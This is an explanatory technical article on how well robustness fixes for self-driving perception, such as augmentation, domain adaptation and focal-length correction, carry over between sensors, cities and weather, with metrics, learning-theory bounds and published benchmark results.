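# How well robustness fixes in autonomous driving transfer between environments and sensors

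## Sensors, environments and what it means for a fix to transfer

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software uses sensor readings to identify what surrounds the car (perception), predicts where other road users will go, and plans a path. Most perception software today is a neural network trained on recordings in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Such a network tends to do best on roads, weather and sensors like those in its training recordings. Developers have devised many fixes, or mitigations, to help it cope with fog, glare, sensor noise, unfamiliar streets or deliberate attacks. A fix may change the training, the inputs, the model, the sensors or the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive.

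The source is the setting in which developers built and tuned a fix, and the target is the different setting in which someone then tests it. A fix transfers if the improvement it brought in the source carries over to the target. Driving quality in the target does not by itself show whether a fix transferred, because a model may drive well there without help from the fix, or still drive poorly even though the fix helped.

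### How a car perceives

A camera records colour, edges and lighting, so it is the sensor used to read signs and tell a red light from a green one, but a flat image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a point cloud, a set of points with accurate positions in three dimensions. The points carry little information about what kind of object they lie on, and they thin out with distance. Radar uses radio waves. It reaches farther than lidar and measures an object's speed from the Doppler shift (the change in frequency of an echo off something that moves), but its echoes are sparser and place objects less precisely. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a public driving dataset of that name, gives lidar's typical range as 50 to 150 metres and radar's as 200 to 300. It argues for carrying all three sensors because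 each fails in different conditions. Waymo, which operates a driverless taxi service, gives a similar reason in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), where it says that radar keeps working in the heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera.

The software then combines the readings. *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radar-camera design in which one network turns the images into features, arrays of numbers that encode what the image contains, and another does the same for the radar points. The software projects both sets of features onto a common map of the ground seen from above, called the bird's-eye view, and merges them. A last stage uses the merged features to predict boxes, each with a category, position, size, heading and speed. A change in one sensor's readings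 therefore passes through every later step.

### What differs between sensor setups

A spinning lidar carries a stack of lasers, or beams, each of which sweeps a ring around the car. The nuScenes cars had 32 beams, while *TOLiD* (2026) lists 64 for the widely used SemanticKITTI and Waymo Open datasets. It also lists a forward-facing lidar with roughly 150 channels, a 60-degree horizontal field of view and a range of up to 300 metres. More beams usually put more points on a distant pedestrian, but the layout of the beams matters too. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a comparison of roadside lidars, an 80-beam and a 128-beam configuration gave similar results because their downward beams had nearly the same layout. Mechanical lidars rotate and cover 360 degrees, while solid-state lidars are compact and easier to place on a car but have a limited field of view (*All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025).

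Lidars also differ in wavelength. The two in common use are 905 and 1,550 nanometres, because of eye-safety limits and the need to suppress ambient light, and surveys disagree on which works better in bad weather. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) favours 1,550 nm in heavy fog because those lasers emit at higher power. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that water absorbs 1,550 nm light over 100 times more strongly than 905 nm light, and cites comparisons in which 905 nm had twice the range in heavy rain and 60% more in fog. Part of the disagreement may come from whether a comparison uses equal power or runs each laser at its permitted limit.

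A camera's focal length determines how large objects appear in its images. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* is about *fH/Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is therefore 60 pixels tall when *f* = 1,200 and 100 pixels tall when *f* = 2,000. Mounting height and tilt set where the road falls in the image, and the arrangement of the cameras determines which views overlap. On the nuScenes cars, the front and side cameras each had a 70-degree field of view and the rear camera had 110 degrees.

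Sensor setups differ even within one company. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024), while the fifth generation, used on Jaguar cars, has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to the news site Electrek. The new Ojai vans carry the sixth generation, and Garcia (2026) reported that they run alongside the Jaguars in Los Angeles, so Waymo now operates two sensor setups in the same city. Waymo (2026) says that it rearranges the sensors again for each additional type of vehicle.

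### What differs between environments

A car's environment consists of the weather, light, place, road layout, other traffic and local rules. Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore partly because the two cities differ in vegetation, buildings, vehicles, road markings and the side of the road on which people drive. Of their annotated frames, 19.4% were recorded in rain and 11.6% at night. They used two cars with an identical sensor layout, so a comparison between Boston and Singapore keeps the sensor setup constant. Comparisons between datasets rarely do, as three of the most used datasets show.

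| Dataset | Lidar | Cameras | Places | Night and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 beams | Front-facing stereo pair | Karlsruhe | Neither |
| nuScenes | 32 beams | Six, all round | Boston, Singapore | Both |
| Waymo Open | 64 beams | Five | Three places in the USA | Both |

A detector trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes encounters new cities, rain, darkness and half as many lidar beams all at once, so the drop in its score does not show how much each change contributed. Researchers call any such difference between source and target data a domain shift. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) lists weather, geography, traffic culture and sensor generations among the causes of domain shift.

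### The kinds of fix

The fixes fall into eight kinds, and a working system usually combines several.

- Training-data augmentation alters the training examples so that the network meets more variety. *ST3D* (2021), a method for lidar detectors, randomly stretches and shrinks the labelled cars in the point cloud, because typical car sizes differ between datasets.
- Input cleaning removes a disturbance before the network processes the data. Software can delete the stray points that bad weather leaves in a point cloud; a car can also simply wash its cameras, as Waymo's do.
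- Domain adaptation adjusts the model with data from the target, usually without labels. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, distinguish two main routes. Feature alignment trains the network until a second network can no longer tell from its features whether an image came from source or target. In self-training, a "teacher" copy of the model labels the target images and a "student" copy learns from those provisional labels.
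- Domain generalisation uses source data only and aims at targets from which the model has had nothing. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reviews over 40 such methods for the step from synthetic to real images.
- Test-time adaptation updates the model while it runs, from the unlabelled data it meets. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies it to systems in which one learned model covers the whole way from sensor data to driving plan.
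- Sensor fusion combines sensors so that one can cover for another, for instance lidar and radar where dirt or glare limits the camera.
- Defences against attack protect the system from inputs that someone has manipulated on purpose. Adversarial training, a common one, mixes manipulated inputs into the training data.
- Limits on operation keep the car out of conditions that it handles badly. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to drive, and an operator who narrows it leaves the model as it was.

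### How researchers score perception

A detector assigns a confidence value to each box it outputs. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more of the real objects (recall rises), but usually a larger share of the accepted boxes is false (precision falls). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes, and a perfect score is 100.

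The result depends on what counts as a correct box. In the KITTI protocol, as *ST3D* applies it to cars, the predicted box and the true box must reach an intersection over union of 0.7: the volume or area they share, divided by what they cover together. The nuScenes protocol looks at the distance *d* between the two centres on the ground. It computes AP for four thresholds and averages over thresholds and classes:

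$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}, \qquad D = \{0.5, 1, 2, 4\}\ \text{metres}$$

Caesar and colleagues matched detections to objects by center distance instead of overlap because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error can reduce the overlap to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that lidar data is often too sparse to estimate an object's exact extent. An mAP of 40, or a gain of 10 points, therefore means something different under center-distance matching than under overlap matching.

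The usual score for labelling every pixel or lidar point is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of points correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number wrongly assigned to it and FN is the number missed. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. If a model labels 80 road points correctly, misses 10 and wrongly labels 10 others as road, its score for road is 80%.

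Both scores are averages over classes, and an improvement on cars can hide a loss on pedestrians.

### Three questions about transfer

A model's score on the target data measures how well it works there, and it can be compared with the score of an oracle, a model trained on labelled target data. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on nuScenes, applied without retraining to KITTI and Waymo Open, reached 90 to 91% of the score of classifiers retrained there. This is encouraging for the classifier but doesn't show whether any fix transfers, because the comparison did not test the classifier with and without a fix.

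Whether the gain survives is a question about a difference. The gain has to come from two runs in the same setting:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{score with the fix} - \text{score without it}$$

$$\text{Retained gain} = \frac{\text{gain in the target}}{\text{gain in the source}}$$

A hypothetical fix against glare might add 10 points of mAP in the city where its developers tuned it and 2 points in another city, so it would retain 20% of its gain. The retained gain would be the same whether the model in the second city scored 35 mAP or 75.

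A fix does harm in the target if its gain there is below zero, meaning that the car would do better without it. Machine-learning research has a related term, negative transfer, which *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines as the case where data or knowledge from the source lowers performance in the target. This definition compares using source data with not using them, but a fix can do harm even where the source data are useful.

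Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a reason for keeping level and gain apart. Suppose one model scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on shifted images, yet it loses 14 points to the shift where the first loses 5. They therefore use two measures. Relative robustness is the gain from the fix on the shifted images. Effective robustness is how far a model's shifted score is above the one that ordinary models with the same standard score would reach. A fix can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness, so a developer who looks only at the size of the drop may keep a fix that makes the shifted score worse. On shifted video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50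 networks among them (a common image model) scored on average 8.5 points lower than without the fix.

Retained gain is unreliable when a fix does almost nothing in the source, because small measurement errors then change the ratio a lot. In that case it is better to report the two gains in points. Domain adaptation aims at one particular target from the start, so the useful comparison is whether a method tuned for one pair of datasets brings a similar gain on another pair.

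### The closed gap, and how weak reference models flatter it

Work on adaptation mostly reports a third quantity. The source-only baseline is the model trained on source data and run on the target with no fix. The closed gap is the share of the distance from that baseline to the oracle that the fix recovers:

$$\text{Closed gap} = \frac{\text{fix} - \text{source-only}}{\text{oracle} - \text{source-only}}$$

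If the source-only model scores 30 mAP in the target, the model with the fix scores 42 and the oracle scores 70, the fix closes 12 of the 40 points between the source-only model and the oracle, or 30% of the gap. The calculation works with any score. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses a score that combines mAP with errors in position, size and heading.

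The closed gap and the retained gain measure different things and can lead to different conclusions about how well a fix transfers. For example, the glare fix added 2 points in the second city, which would close half the gap if the oracle there scored only 4 points above the baseline.

The quantity also depends on two models that have nothing to do with the fix. One can rewrite it as 1 − (oracle − fix) / (oracle − source-only). A worse baseline enlarges the denominator, so the closed gap rises although the model with the fix has not changed. A worse oracle shrinks numerator and denominator by the same amount, which also raises the result as long as the fix has some positive gain. With the invented numbers:

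| Reference models | Source-only | With fix | Oracle | Gain | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 42 | 70 | 12 | 30% |
| Poorly trained oracle | 30 | 42 | 60 | 12 | 40% |
| Better-trained source-only model | 37 | 42 | 70 | 5 | 15% |

The fault described in the bottom row occurs in published work. Adaptation methods often use stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights, neither of which needs target data, while the source-only model in the same comparison uses neither. When Kay and colleagues added both to the reference models, the source-only model gained 7.2 points and the oracle 2.6 on street images with artificial fog. Several published methods performed worse than a baseline built this way, so gains from better general training had been credited to adaptation. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) had already found that the source-only model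 was a strong baseline in retests on image classification.

The closed gap can also fall below 0% or above 100%. *ST3D* reports values from −38% to 116%. The highest is for a car detector that was adapted from Waymo Open to KITTI and beat its oracle, presumably in part because it was trained on Waymo's much larger label set and the oracle had only KITTI's labels. The lowest is for an older method that corrects for car size, used to move a detector from nuScenes to KITTI and scored by box overlap in the bird's-eye view. Scored by 3D overlap, the same run closed 6% of the gap, so whether the fix did harm depends on the metric. *UADA3D* (2024) reports the plain change in mAP beside the closed gap, which makes such cases easier to spot.

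Even with a fair baseline and a fair oracle, scores for adapted object detectors can still be too high because researchers choose settings using labelled target data. Kay and colleagues point out that all published work on adapting object detectors, including their own, does this, although a developer facing a new city without labels could not. They treat the resulting scores as an upper bound.

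## Why a fix tuned to one setting can fail in another

A fix often relies on details of the setting where developers tuned it, such as a lidar's beam spacing or a camera's focal length. An inequality from learning theory describes the general problem. For lidars and cameras, simple geometry is enough to estimate how large the effect can be.

### A limit on the error in the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit, or bound, on the error that a model trained in one domain makes in another. They consider a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. A domain, in their definition, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the correct answer for each input. A model's error is the probability that its answer is wrong. Take a family of models,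 for instance every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. Every model *h* in the family satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_T is the error in the target and ε_S the error in the source. The full theorem adds a correction for estimating the divergence *d* from a limited number of examples.

The divergence depends on the family of models as well as on the data. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. If two networks in the family agree on nearly all daytime (source) images but disagree on 30% of night (target) images, half the divergence is at least about 30%. Differences between the domains that don't change any model's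 answer don't increase the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. It is small if one model could do well in both settings, and large if the two settings require different answers to the same input.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model.

1. In the target, the trained model can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree.
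2. Their disagreement in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence.
3. In the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

The target error is therefore at most the trained model's source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the joint model's errors in both domains. If these three terms are 5%, 10% and 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

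A developer can estimate the first two terms without labels from the target. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a separate classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. If it misclassifies 10% of each group, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6 out of a possible 2. Estimating λ requires target labels, and a developer with enough of them to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

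### Lowering one term can raise another

Feature alignment is designed to reduce the divergence, but it may also discard information that the task needs, which raises λ. Suppose alignment cuts the half-divergence in the example above from 10% to 2% but raises λ from 4% to 15%. The upper bound on the target error then rises from 19% to 22%, even though the network's features for the two domains are more similar.

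*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites measurements in which the best joint error was much higher on features from a well-known alignment method than on features from an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained on the source domain can never be approximately correct in the target domain.

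Other fixes raise the error on the source data. Many domain generalisation methods add a penalty to the training objective when the network behaves differently across several source domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that such methods had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar data than plain training on most problems, but plain training scored higher on the unfamiliar data. The suggested reason is that the penalty competes with the ordinary training objective and makes the model worse everywhere. A developer who chose by the size of the drop would pick the wrong method, as in the image-classification results of Taori and colleagues.

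Later versions of the theory have the same difficulty. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) derives a bound without λ, but it assumes that the family of models can closely approximate each domain's correct labelling rule. It also replaces λ with the error from applying one domain's rule in the other, which a developer can't measure without target labels either. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the bound to models that first predict human-readable attributes and then derive the answer from them. Its bound adds a fourth term to the original three, which grows with the error in the predicted attributes, so the extra stage adds another possible source of error in the target.

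### Lidar rings on a distant car

A spinning lidar draws rings on an upright surface about *r*θ apart, where *r* is the distance to the surface and θ is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians. Velodyne's data sheets give this angle as 0.4° for the 64-beam *HDL-64E S3* and 1.33° for the *HDL-32E* (2018), and Velodyne (2015) gives 2° for the 16-beam VLP-16. For a car 1.5 metres high, this works out as follows.

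| Lidar | Beam angle | Ring spacing at 30 m | Average rings on the car at 30 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL-64E S3 | 0.4° | 0.21 m | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| HDL-32E | 1.33° | 0.70 m | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| VLP-16 | 2° | 1.05 m | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The 0.4° figure is a simplification. In the 64-beam unit, the upper 32 lasers are about a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 about half a degree. The upper group covers a car 30 metres away, so nearly nine rings would hit it.

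The number of points on a car falls with the square of the distance, because the rings and the points along each ring both spread out. If the two larger units have the same horizontal step, a car 30 metres from the 32-beam lidar returns about as many points as a car 55 metres from the 64-beam lidar. A network that has learned how many points to expect from a car at a given distance will therefore be wrong about most cars after a switch from one lidar to the other.

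Snowflakes return isolated points, so a snow filter might delete every point with fewer than eight neighbours within 30 centimetres. This example assumes a horizontal step of 0.2°, which is within the range of both units. On a car 30 metres from the 64-beam lidar, a point in the middle of the door has about 14 neighbours: four on its own ring and five on each of the rings above and below. On the 32-beam lidar, the adjacent rings are 70 centimetres away, so only the four on its own ring count, and the filter deletes the whole car. By the same arithmetic, the filter keeps cars out to about 38 metres on the first lidar and about 21 metres on the second.

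The developer could make the radius grow with distance and beam angle, but this fixes the fault only if someone enters the right angle for each new lidar.

Augmentation can have the same problem. Deleting every second ring from 64-beam recordings imitates a 32-beam lidar, so it should help on a car that has one. It does not prepare the network for a lidar with more beams than the source, because deleting rings never produces denser point clouds.

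### Focal length and distance

A camera's focal length affects distance estimates in a similar way. A model that judges distance from image size alone has in effect learned that an object *H* metres tall that appears *h* pixels tall is *fH/h* metres away, where *f* is the training camera's focal length.

Suppose the training camera has a focal length of 1,260 pixels and the new one 2,060. A car 1.5 metres high and 40 metres away is 77 pixels tall in the new camera. The model computes 1,260 × 1.5 / 77, which places the car at about 24.5 metres. If the cameras were swapped, the model would place the same car at about 65 metres, which is the more dangerous error.

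The error is a fixed share of the distance, here 39%, so it exceeds 4 metres for anything farther than about 10 metres. The nuScenes protocol accepts errors of up to 4 metres, so a detector with this fault would get almost no credit for distant cars, even if it found every one of them in the image. Software usually shrinks images before the network processes them, which reduces the focal length in pixels by the same factor, so two cameras should be compared by their focal lengths after resizing. Real networks also use other cues, such as where a car meets the road, so they may not follow the formula exactly.

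Scores on real data are consistent with the explanation. In *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a camera-only detector on nuScenes and tested it on two other datasets. It scored 4.0 mAP on Waymo Open, compared with 55.2 for an oracle, and 11.2 on Lyft, compared with 60.2 for an oracle. Lyft's cameras resemble those of nuScenes in focal length and arrangement, but the loss there was only a little smaller, so focal length can't be the only cause.

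Their main fix has the network estimate distance as if a reference camera had taken the picture. The software then multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the real focal length to the reference one. With 1,260 as the reference, the network would still output 24.5 metres for the car above, and multiplying by 2,060/1,260 gives 40 metres. This step alone raised the score on Waymo from 4.0 to 27.2 mAP. It lowers λ in the bound because, without it, no model that uses only the pixels can be right for both cameras, since a car 77 pixels tall is at a different distance for each.

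CAM-Convs, an earlier method that also gives the network information about the camera, had helped networks that predict depth from images generalise better. In this comparison it added 0.5 points on Waymo and 3.3 on Lyft, but lost 0.4 when Wang and colleagues trained on Lyft and tested on nuScenes. Even when the cause of a failure is known, a fix aimed at it may not work in a different kind of model.

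Wang and colleagues also tested feature alignment between nuScenes and Waymo:

| Detector trained on nuScenes, tested on Waymo | mAP |
|---|---|
| No fix | 4.0 |
| Alignment with target images | 0.4 |
| Focal-length correction | 27.2 |
| Correction, plus alignment with target images | 5.4 |
| Correction, plus alignment across focal lengths within the source | 29.2 |

Alignment with the target images wiped out most of the benefit of the correction. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Alignment aims to remove every difference between the datasets, but removing most of them may not help the network judge distance. The images also have different shapes, so the software had to pad one set with blank borders. Alignment uses a second network to tell the datasets apart, and that network could do so by detecting the padding. Training the detector to hide the padding made its features noisy. When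 Wang and colleagues instead aligned only source images, grouped by simulated focal length, the score rose by 2 points.

### Constants tuned on source data

Most fixes contain numbers that someone has to choose, such as the radius of a filter, the strength of an augmentation or the weight of a penalty. Developers usually pick the values that score best on source validation data, but the best values may be different in another setting.

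Wang and colleagues took a detector that already had the focal-length correction and added an augmentation that randomly tilts the training images up and down, as if the camera's pitch had changed. They tried it at several strengths.

| Range of random pitch | mAP on Waymo | mAP on Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.2 |
| 0.01 | 28.4 | 26.0 |
| 0.02 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| 0.03 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| 0.04 | 24.7 | 27.5 |

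A developer who tuned the augmentation on Lyft would have chosen a range of 0.02, which gave the largest gain there, 5.1 points, but lowered the score on Waymo by 1.3 points. The weaker setting of 0.01 helped on both datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the nuScenes and Lyft cameras are mounted at different heights, which a change of pitch partly imitates, while the nuScenes and Waymo cameras differ mainly in the direction they face. They report one score per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, so the loss on Waymo may be partly chance, though this is less likely for the larger gain on Lyft.

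Corrections for typical car size, which the section on tests across datasets takes up, also depend on values that differ between places.

The weight given to each dataset in training is another such number. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on many labelled source examples mixed with a few labelled target examples. The target weight that minimises their bound on target error depends on how far apart the domains are and how many examples each has. In an example with about 1,600 input features, once there are 3,130 labelled target examples, giving the source data any weight makes the result worse, however much source data is available. A weight that suited the first months in a new city could therefore make the model worse after a year of labelling there.

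A fix can keep its full gain in mAP in a new setting while the car, still using its old confidence cut-off, misses more pedestrians than before. Developers set this cut-off, for instance at 0.5, and the car ignores any box that scores below it. If fog makes the network less confident, correct boxes can fall below the cut-off. mAP can hide this problem because average precision covers all cut-offs and uses confidence only to rank the boxes.

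### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the source for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink was a good predictor in the training images, but a patient whom no doctor had yet examined would have no ink marks. The blank borders in Wang and colleagues' experiment are a shortcut in driving data.

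In the ink case, a model has to use the shortcut to get the best possible score on source data. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a different failure, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on source data. Some of them may rely on a car's shape and others on its shadow. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights, determine which one the developer gets.

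To test for this, they trained models that differed only in such choices, confirmed that the models scored alike on data from the source, and then ran them on stress tests, such as images with added noise. The models' stress-test results differed in every field they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They did not test driving, but the image-recognition networks they tested are closely related to those in cars.

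The two failures call for different remedies. If the source data mislead the model, every trained copy fails the same way, and retraining with another seed won't help. Distance estimates tied to one focal length are an example, since the image alone does not determine distance. If the training procedure is underspecified, some copies do well in the target setting and others do badly, so the developer needs either data that separates them or a stress test to choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that steering training towards the better models need not lower the source score. The complete method of Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. It raised the score on nuScenes from 32.8 to 33.7 mAP and the score on Waymo from 4.0 to 29.7.

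Underspecification also explains why the divergence in the bound can be so large. This divergence measures how much more two models can disagree in the target than in the source, and an underspecified procedure produces pairs of models that disagree more in the target.

If one training run with the fix scores 3 points higher in the target than one run without it, the difference may come from the random seed. Separating the effect of the fix from this variation takes several runs of each.

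Augmentation is often a remedy for shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as removing features, so that a network trained on images with randomly changed colours stops relying on colour. This helps when the removed feature varies between settings, but it can hurt when the task needs that feature, as a car needs colour to read a traffic light. The next section covers whether artificial fog and rain remove the features that real weather changes.

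### Choosing a model without target data

Even a good method needs someone to choose its settings, and in a new place the developer has no labelled data to choose with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this problem with image classifiers. They compared eight methods for domain generalisation with plain training on seven collections of images, each divided into several domains. They hid one domain at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in total. For each method they chose the settings in three ways:

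- by the score on held-out images from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain resembles them;
- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the scores on the one left out, which assumes that the test domain is a further draw from the same population of domains;
- by the score on labelled images from the test domain, which a developer would not have in practice.

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. The averages hide large differences between datasets, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is one example. IRM is meant to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Its results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain, were as follows.

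| How they chose the settings | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Gain on Colored MNIST | Gain on DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Leaving out one domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 | −5.5 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 | −5.6 |

IRM's gain of 11.7 points on Colored MNIST requires labels from the target. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture, IRM lost more than 5 points with every way of choosing its settings that was tested. IRM was designed for the kind of shift that Colored MNIST contains, and its loss on DomainNet shows that success on one kind of shift implies little about another.

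Their result does not prove that the methods are useless. The collections include tasks that developers of driving systems don't face, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that some of the methods might improve on plain training under other conditions, and they propose self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic test. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) analyses plain training on several domains theoretically and checks the analysis on the same testbed, but with linear models, which are much simpler than the networks in a car.

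The problem applies directly to driving because, as Kay and colleagues pointed out, research on adapting object detectors uses labelled target data to choose settings. Any company with data from several cities can use the leave-one-out approach, but it needs enough cities to represent those added later, and a developer with recordings from Boston and Singapore has only two.

### Fixes that depend on an outside signal

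Some fixes use information that does not come from the car's own sensors, such as a detailed map, a correction signal for satellite positioning, a traffic light that broadcasts its state, or a weather warning. These fixes can fail because the information is not available in the new place or arrives late. For example, a rule that keeps cars off roads under a flood alert works only where an authority issues such alerts in time.

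Suppose that a signal is available a share *c* of the time. The gain is then

$$\text{Gain} = c \times (\text{effect with the signal}) + (1-c) \times (\text{effect without it})$$

Suppose the fix adds 10 points when the signal is present and subtracts 1 point when it is absent, because the model has come to rely on it. In a city with 95% coverage, the average gain is 9.45 points, and the loss is too small for developers to notice. In a city with 20% coverage, the average gain is 1.2 points, about 13% of the gain in the first city. With no coverage, the fix lowers the score by 1 point.

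The focal-length correction has a mild version of this weakness, because it takes the focal length from the car's calibration record. If the recorded value is off by 5%, every corrected distance is too, an error of 2 metres at 40 metres.

### What the bound cannot settle

The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, using labelled reviews of other products to tell favourable clothing reviews from unfavourable ones. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They state that their curves are not numerical estimates of the true error. Their distance estimate was also a lower limit on the divergence, but a valid bound needs an upper limit.

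The correction for limited samples is a further obstacle for neural networks because it grows with the complexity of the family of models. For a family with a complexity measure of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the correction alone stays above 100% under the published formula until there are more than 600 million unlabelled examples from each domain.

The experiment did support the theory in a weaker sense. Sources with a larger estimated distance from the target gave higher errors, and the mixture of source and target data that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low error. The theory is useful for ranking sources by how well they suit a target, at least in a task where λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues judged λ negligible for reviews, since a word like "excellent" is favourable whatever the product, but it is not negligible for two cameras with different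 focal lengths.

Error can be low even when the bound on it is high. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, the nuScenes classifier performed nearly as well as retrained ones, although places and sensors had changed.

A more basic limitation is that the inequality bounds the error of one model, while the gain from a fix is the difference between the errors of two. Suppose the bound is 30% without the fix and 20% with it. The true errors could be 8% without it and 12% with it, so the fix would do harm even though it lowers the bound. The only way to find out whether the fix helps is to compare the two models in the target setting. The theorem also applies to yes-or-no answers, while a detector must output positions, sizes and headings as well, and other ways of counting errors lead to different bounds.

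## Tests with artificial weather and image damage

Comparing a model with and without a fix in bad weather requires labelled recordings of bad weather, which are scarce. Researchers therefore often use software to add fog, snow, noise or blur to clear images that already have labels. The labels stay valid because nothing in the scene has moved, and every image exists in a clear and a damaged version. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a gain on such images also appears in real bad weather.

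### How a corruption benchmark works

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classification. Their software applies 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each comes in five strengths, so every test image has 75 damaged versions. The benchmark score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and the relative score (rPC) divides it by the score on clear images:

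$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clear}}}$$

Developers must not train on the 15 test corruptions. The benchmark provides four others for choosing settings.

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector, on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. It scored 36.4 AP on clear test images and 12.2 mPC on the damaged ones, so its rPC was 33%.

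On this benchmark, the gain from a fix is the difference between mPC with and without it. The relative score can mislead, just as the size of a drop can. One version of the detector kept 100.5% of its clear-weather score in rain, while the ordinary version kept 99.3%, but it scored 21.0 AP in rain against 27.6 for the ordinary version.

### Large gains on artificial damage, small ones in real weather

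Michaelis and colleagues tested a fix called stylised training. For every training image, the software makes a copy with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The copy keeps the original shapes but not the original textures, so the network learns to rely more on shape. Training on the copies alone produced the poor detector in the example above. Training on both the originals and the copies worked better.

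| Test images | Originals only | Originals and painted copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 36.3 | −0.1 |
| Cityscapes, 15 artificial corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | +5.0 |
| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | +7.5 |
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | +0.4 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | +0.6 |
| BDD100K, real night (trained on daytime images) | 21.5 | 22.5 | +1.0 |

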